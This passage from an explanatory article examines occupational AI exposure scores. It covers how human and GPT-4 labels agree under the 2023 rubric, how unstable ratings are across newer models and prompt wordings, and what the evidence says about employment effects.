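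Some of the cases where reported use exceeded the prediction are harder to believe. Construction equipment operators, for example, reported 61% use, compared with a predicted 20%. Some of these reported rates may be based on as few as 20 respondents, so they are weak evidence against the labels.

Occupation scores are also weak predictors of whether an individual worker uses AI. A worker's exact occupation explains only 17.6% of the variation in who uses AI, so no occupation score could explain more, and zeta explains 8.1%. Differences between people who do the same tasks matter much more. When the researchers accounted for some workers using AI more than others across all their tasks, the explained variation in use for particular tasks rose from 11% to 44%.

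Bick and colleagues also criticise measures built from chat records, including Massenkoff and McCrory's. Software that sorts chats into O*NET tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it assigns too many chats to generic tasks. It classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. The criticism is convincing for comparisons between occupations. Workers may not notice AI built into other software, so the survey could undercount AI use, and the researchers treat their estimates as a lower bound.

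### Why a high score is not a forecast of job loss

Even a perfect prediction of use would not determine the effect on employment. Steele and Cruz illustrate this with an analyst who produces ten reports using ten units of software and ten hours of work. If the software becomes twice as efficient, output rises to 13.3 reports if the software and the analyst depend on each other, and to 14.8 if one easily replaces the other. Keeping output at ten reports would take 6.7 hours in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Hours need not fall at all if cheaper reports attract enough new customers, and the analyst's exposure score could be the same in every case.

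Exposure is easy to confuse with automation. Steele and Cruz argue that exposure need not mean displacement, but in their table of measures they describe the ratings made with GPT as the share of tasks an LLM "can fully automate". In GPT-4's separate automation ratings, that share is under 2%.

Evidence on employment so far is mixed. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% who had none, and found no significant difference in how unemployment had changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a gap of about one percentage point. They did find a 14% drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations, though it was barely significant. Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations.

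LLMs may not be the cause of the fall in entry-level employment. Steele and Cruz cite work by Lambert and Schindler, who found that remote work explains it better. Jobs suited to remote work are largely the jobs exposed to generative AI (correlation 0.7), so an exposure score will pick up the effects of both. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also points to a decline that began before the technology arrived, and such a decline cannot be wholly due to LLMs.

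As predictors of hiring, the scores have also done poorly beside newer measures. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) tests three measures, including the 2023 scores, against firms' job postings after the release of the coding agent Claude Code 2.0. None was significant at the 5% level once the analysis included a measure of each firm's exposure to AI agents. (That measure is called the "agentic beta" and has nothing to do with the beta of 2023.)

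The evidence for using exposure scores in combination is better. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues found that no single score predicts unemployment risk well, but that five sets of scores together, including the 2023 one, explain 29.8% of the variation in that risk between occupations. Lund and colleagues call the scores "signals, not forecasts". A high score is a reason to look at an occupation's hiring, pay and demand, the data needed to forecast job loss.

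## How far human raters, GPT-4 and later models agree

An occupation's score is an average of labels, so its accuracy depends on theirs. The August 2023 version of *GPTs are GPTs* compares the human labels with GPT-4's, task by task. It reports the agreement rate, which is the share of tasks where both labels are the same, and the correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of labels move together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

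"GPTs are GPTs" measures agreement separately for each score. For alpha, two raters agree if both chose E1 or neither did. For zeta, they agree if both called the task exposed (E1 or E2) or both chose E0. For beta, they agree only if both chose the same label (E0, E1 or E2). The table shows agreement rates, with correlations in brackets.

| Score | People and GPT-4 (Rubric 1) | People and GPT-4 (Rubric 2) | GPT-4 under Rubrics 1 and 2 |
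|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 80.8% (0.223) | 81.8% (0.221) | 91.1% (0.611) |
| Beta | 65.6% (0.591) | 65.6% (0.538) | 76.0% (0.705) |
| Zeta | 82.1% (0.654) | 79.5% (0.589) | 82.4% (0.680) |

Human raters and GPT-4 under Rubric 1 agreed on just over 80% of tasks for both alpha, which counts only E1, and zeta, which counts E1 and E2. But the correlation between their ratings was 0.223 for alpha and 0.654 for zeta. Alpha can combine high agreement with a low correlation because E1 is a rare label, and two raters who seldom use a label will agree on most tasks by not using it.

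### How much agreement chance would produce

"GPTs are GPTs" does not report chance agreement, but its rounded averages allow a rough estimate. People labelled about 15% of tasks E1, and GPT-4 about 14%. If GPT-4 had assigned its E1 labels at random, both would have chosen E1 on 2% of tasks (0.15 × 0.14) and neither on 73% (0.85 × 0.86). They would therefore have agreed on 75% of tasks by chance, compared with the actual rate of 80.8%. A rater who never used E1 would have agreed with people on 85% of tasks, more than GPT-4 did.

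The same figures show that people and GPT-4 seldom gave E1 to the same tasks. Out of 100 tasks, people chose E1 for 15 and GPT-4 for 14, a total of 29 E1 labels. They disagreed about E1 on 19.2 tasks, each of which has one E1 label. The other 9.8 labels must be pairs on the same task, so both chose E1 on only about 5 tasks. GPT-4 therefore gave E1 to about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1.

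For zeta, human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 82.1% of tasks, well above the 50% or so expected by chance. People called 47% of tasks exposed and GPT-4 called 56% exposed, including about nine in ten of those that people did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.23 for alpha, 0.44 for beta and 0.64 for zeta.

Subtracting the published agreement rates also shows which labels people and GPT-4 confused. If two raters agree on zeta but not on beta, both called the task exposed, but one chose E1 and the other E2. That happened on 82.1 − 65.6 = 16.5% of tasks. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

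| The two labels | People and GPT-4 (Rubric 1) | GPT-4 under Rubrics 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| E0 and E2 | 15.2% | 15.1% |
| E0 and E1 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All disagreements | 34.4% | 24.0% |

People and GPT-4 rarely disagreed over whether a task had no exposure or direct exposure (E1). More than nine in ten of their disagreements involve E2, the label that depends on imagining software. The disagreements are a particular problem for alpha, which averages 0.14 with either set of labels even though the two sets mostly assign E1 to different tasks.

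### What people and GPT-4 disagreed about

Eloundou and colleagues did not study the disagreements rigorously, but they name three kinds of task on which people and GPT-4 tended to differ:

- tasks where using an LLM would require several people to change their habits, such as meetings and negotiations
- tasks where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy, such as making decisions and counselling
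- tasks that existing technology can already automate reasonably well, such as making reservations

The three E2 examples in the August rubric (negotiating contracts, prescribing medication and booking a restaurant) match these three kinds of task. They may have been meant to tell raters how to label the hard cases. Raters who follow them will agree with each other more often, whether or not E2 is the right label.

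The way the authors combined labels for detailed work activities (DWAs) doesn't seem to explain the disagreements between human raters and GPT-4. Even when they used whichever human label matched GPT-4's, if any did, the agreement rate stayed about the same.

The 65.6% agreement rate is harder to judge because the August version doesn't report how often the human raters agreed with each other. GPT-4 did nearly as well as another person if two people labelling the same tasks would agree on 70% of them, but much worse if they would agree on 90%. "GPTs are GPTs" treats neither set of labels as the truth, so the comparison can't show which was wrong when they differed. A replication should have at least two people independently label the same sample of tasks and should publish how often they agree.

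### The effect of rewording the rubric

GPT-4 gave the same label to 76.0% of tasks under both wordings of the rubric. On whether a task is exposed at all, its labels matched across the two wordings 82.4% of the time, barely more often than they matched human labels (82.1%). Changing the wording mainly moved tasks between E0 and E2, and E1 labels were much more stable.

The change also lowered the mean beta from 0.33 under Rubric 1 to 0.26 under Rubric 2, across the 750 occupations that could be matched to earlier measures. The human labels gave a mean of 0.29, so rewording the prompt changed the average more than replacing GPT-4 with people did. The second decimal place of a mean exposure score from one prompt is therefore not meaningful, and perhaps the first isn't either.

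### Why occupations look more consistent than tasks

Eloundou and colleagues report a high degree of agreement between people and GPT-4 on occupations, even though the two gave different labels to a third of tasks. Averaging explains much of this, because disagreements about tasks can cancel out within an occupation. The average occupation has about 19 tasks. If two raters disagree about six of them, and each labels three tasks E2 that the other labels E0, their scores for the occupation are identical.

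Errors cancel in this way only if they go in both directions, and some differences between human and GPT-4 labels do not. In jobs that need the most preparation, such as law and pharmacy, mean alpha is 0.23 with human labels and 0.13 with GPT-4's. In jobs that need three to twelve months' preparation, such as bank teller, it is 0.07 with human labels and 0.12 with GPT-4's. A researcher studying whether direct exposure rises with education would find a steep increase with the human labels and almost none with GPT-4's.

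GPT-4 also labelled every task as exposed in more occupations than the human raters did (86 compared with 15). It gave mathematicians an alpha of 100%, while the human raters' highest alpha was 76.5%, for interpreters and translators.

### Newer models with the same rubric

One way to update the GPT-4 scores is to give the rubric to a newer model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave it to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 with identical tasks. According to the summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, the models agreed on only 57 to 73% of labels, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The 65.6% agreement between people and GPT-4 is in the middle of the newer models' agreement range.

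The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that Gemini gave the lowest exposure scores and Claude the highest. GPT-4 had rated economists as 10% exposed, while GPT-5 rated them just over 50% and Claude 80%. The share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51% depending on the model, and the models' rankings of occupations "barely correlate", Yin says in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*.

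The spread that Yin and colleagues found is probably in alpha rather than beta. Claude had the highest mean, 0.51, and GPT-5's scores were on average about twice GPT-4's, so GPT-4's mean can't have been much above 0.25. That is too low to match GPT-4's 2023 averages for beta (0.34) or zeta (0.55), but it is consistent with its alpha of 0.14. If so, Yin and colleagues found the widest disagreement on the score where human and GPT-4 ratings agreed least, and beta may be more stable than their results suggest.

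Accounts of this study differ on what the range of 14% to 51% measures. Northwestern University gives it as the share of the average job's tasks, which fits the 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure in the working paper's abstract. But the Financial Times describes a similar range as the share of at-risk jobs, and in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin gives it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Yin also writes that higher exposure predicted employment gains under one model, but the working paper's abstract reports only that the estimate for US counties went from significantly negative to positive but not statistically significant. The estimated effect on individual workers also varied 2.4-fold in size with the choice of model.

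### The rubric, the models or real progress

Newer models might give higher scores because LLMs can do more than they could in early 2023. According to the Financial Times, Yin attributes part of the rise to this, since newer models' training data includes information about abilities that LLMs lacked then. The rubric doesn't specify a particular LLM, so a newer rater may base its scores on what a newer LLM can do. But scores that strictly followed the rubric's limits on input length and recent facts would leave out much of the progress since 2023.

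Progress between models cannot explain the whole spread, however. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 came out in the same year, 2025, yet the gap between Gemini and Claude is as wide as the entire range. These two models seem to interpret the question differently. Claude rated jobs from chief executive to factory supervisor as highly exposed, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low. The rubric can support either rating, because an LLM can draft a supervisor's rotas and feedback, but tasks with "a high degree of human interaction" are supposed to be rated E0.

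Another explanation, from Lund and colleagues, is that the rubric suits GPT-4 in particular. Eloundou and colleagues tuned the prompt on GPT-4 alone, which supports this explanation. It also means that giving the old prompt to a new model repeats only part of the original method. The tuning may also help explain why GPT-4's scores match observed AI use better than the three newer models' scores do, though the Financial Times suggests that the newer scores may fit future use better.

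A different rubric can produce much closer agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* rates tasks by how feasible it would be to train an AI system on them by reinforcement learning, in which the system improves by trying a task and receiving a reward for success. Three models from different companies scored 17,951 tasks. Their scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks and at about 0.97 across occupations. Their mean occupation scores still differed somewhat, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100.

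Part of this consistency comes from the design. A rater first decides whether a task needs a physical body, and scores it zero if it does. The main model gave 43.9% of tasks a zero for this reason, and the models' answers on this question matched at least 93.6% of the time. Every other task gets the average of eight scores from 1 to 10, which smooths out small differences that could move a task from E1 to E2 under the 2023 rubric.

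As with the earlier measures, much of this index's agreement with the 2023 scores comes from the divide between manual and desk work. Across all tasks, the reinforcement-learning index has an occupation-level correlation of 0.912 with GPT-4's beta and 0.854 with the human version. When physical tasks are excluded, the correlations fall to 0.379 and −0.102. The two indices measure different things, so they need not agree about desk work.

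### Nine models and one index

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what affects the ratings. Nine models from three companies rated 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupation groups, or 1,100 combinations. The rubric keeps the labels E0 to E3 but lowers the threshold to a 25% time saving. Each model gives a probability for every label instead of choosing one. The researchers then weight each activity by how important surveyed workers say it is in their own jobs.

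They measured how consistently two ratings order the 1,100 combinations when one thing changes. A value of 1 would mean perfect consistency, and a constant difference in level does not lower the value.

| What changed | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 |
| Model version within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
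| Model version within Google | 0.745 |

Ratings change little when the same model is run again, so repeated runs of one model give false reassurance. Switching between versions of Google's models changes the ratings as much as switching between companies, so a replication that uses one current model from each company would miss the variation between versions.

The nine models ranked jobs fairly similarly, with correlations between pairs of 0.74 to 0.92. They disagreed far more about how exposed the jobs were, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 25% to 50%, with nothing else changed, cut that share from 29% to 4% but barely altered the ranking. Headline figures such as "19% of workers" are therefore the method's least stable results.

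Changing the rubric affected the ranking more than changing the model did. When one of the models used the original single-label rubric from 2023, agreement with its own ratings under the new rubric was only 0.57, lower than between any two of the nine models. The original rubric also predicted workers' reported AI use slightly less well. This suggests that the 2023 rubric accounts for a good part of the spread that Yin and colleagues found, because forcing a mixed task into one class turns a small difference in judgement into a different label.

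### Carrying the disagreement into later estimates

Henseke and colleagues treat a model's rating of a task as a sum of four parts:

rating = true exposure + error shared by all models + error typical of one model or company + one-off error

Averaging over several models shrinks the last two parts. For the nine models, it raises the reliability of the ratings from 0.75 to 0.96. It does not reduce shared error, which could arise because all the models trained on much the same writing about AI and jobs. If all nine overrated problem-solving, for example, comparing their ratings would not reveal the error. Detecting shared error takes evidence from outside the models, such as workers' reports of their own AI use, but public discussion of AI could bias both the models and the workers in the same direction.

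Henseke and colleagues handle the disagreement they can measure by running every analysis nine times, once with each model's scores, and publishing the full range of results. They also average the nine results and calculate a margin of error that combines ordinary sampling error with the spread between models. Because the score levels are so unstable, they use only each job's rank.

How much the choice of model matters depends on the analysis. Under all nine models, pay in more exposed British occupations fell after 2022 relative to pay in less exposed ones, and differences between models made up only about a twentieth of the uncertainty. (The decline began before ChatGPT, so it is not evidence of an effect of AI.) Online job vacancies also fell in exposed occupations under all nine. But once the researchers allowed for separate trends in jobs suited to remote work, vacancies rose significantly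 under seven models and fell slightly under two. Differences between models then made up 98% of the uncertainty, and the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.
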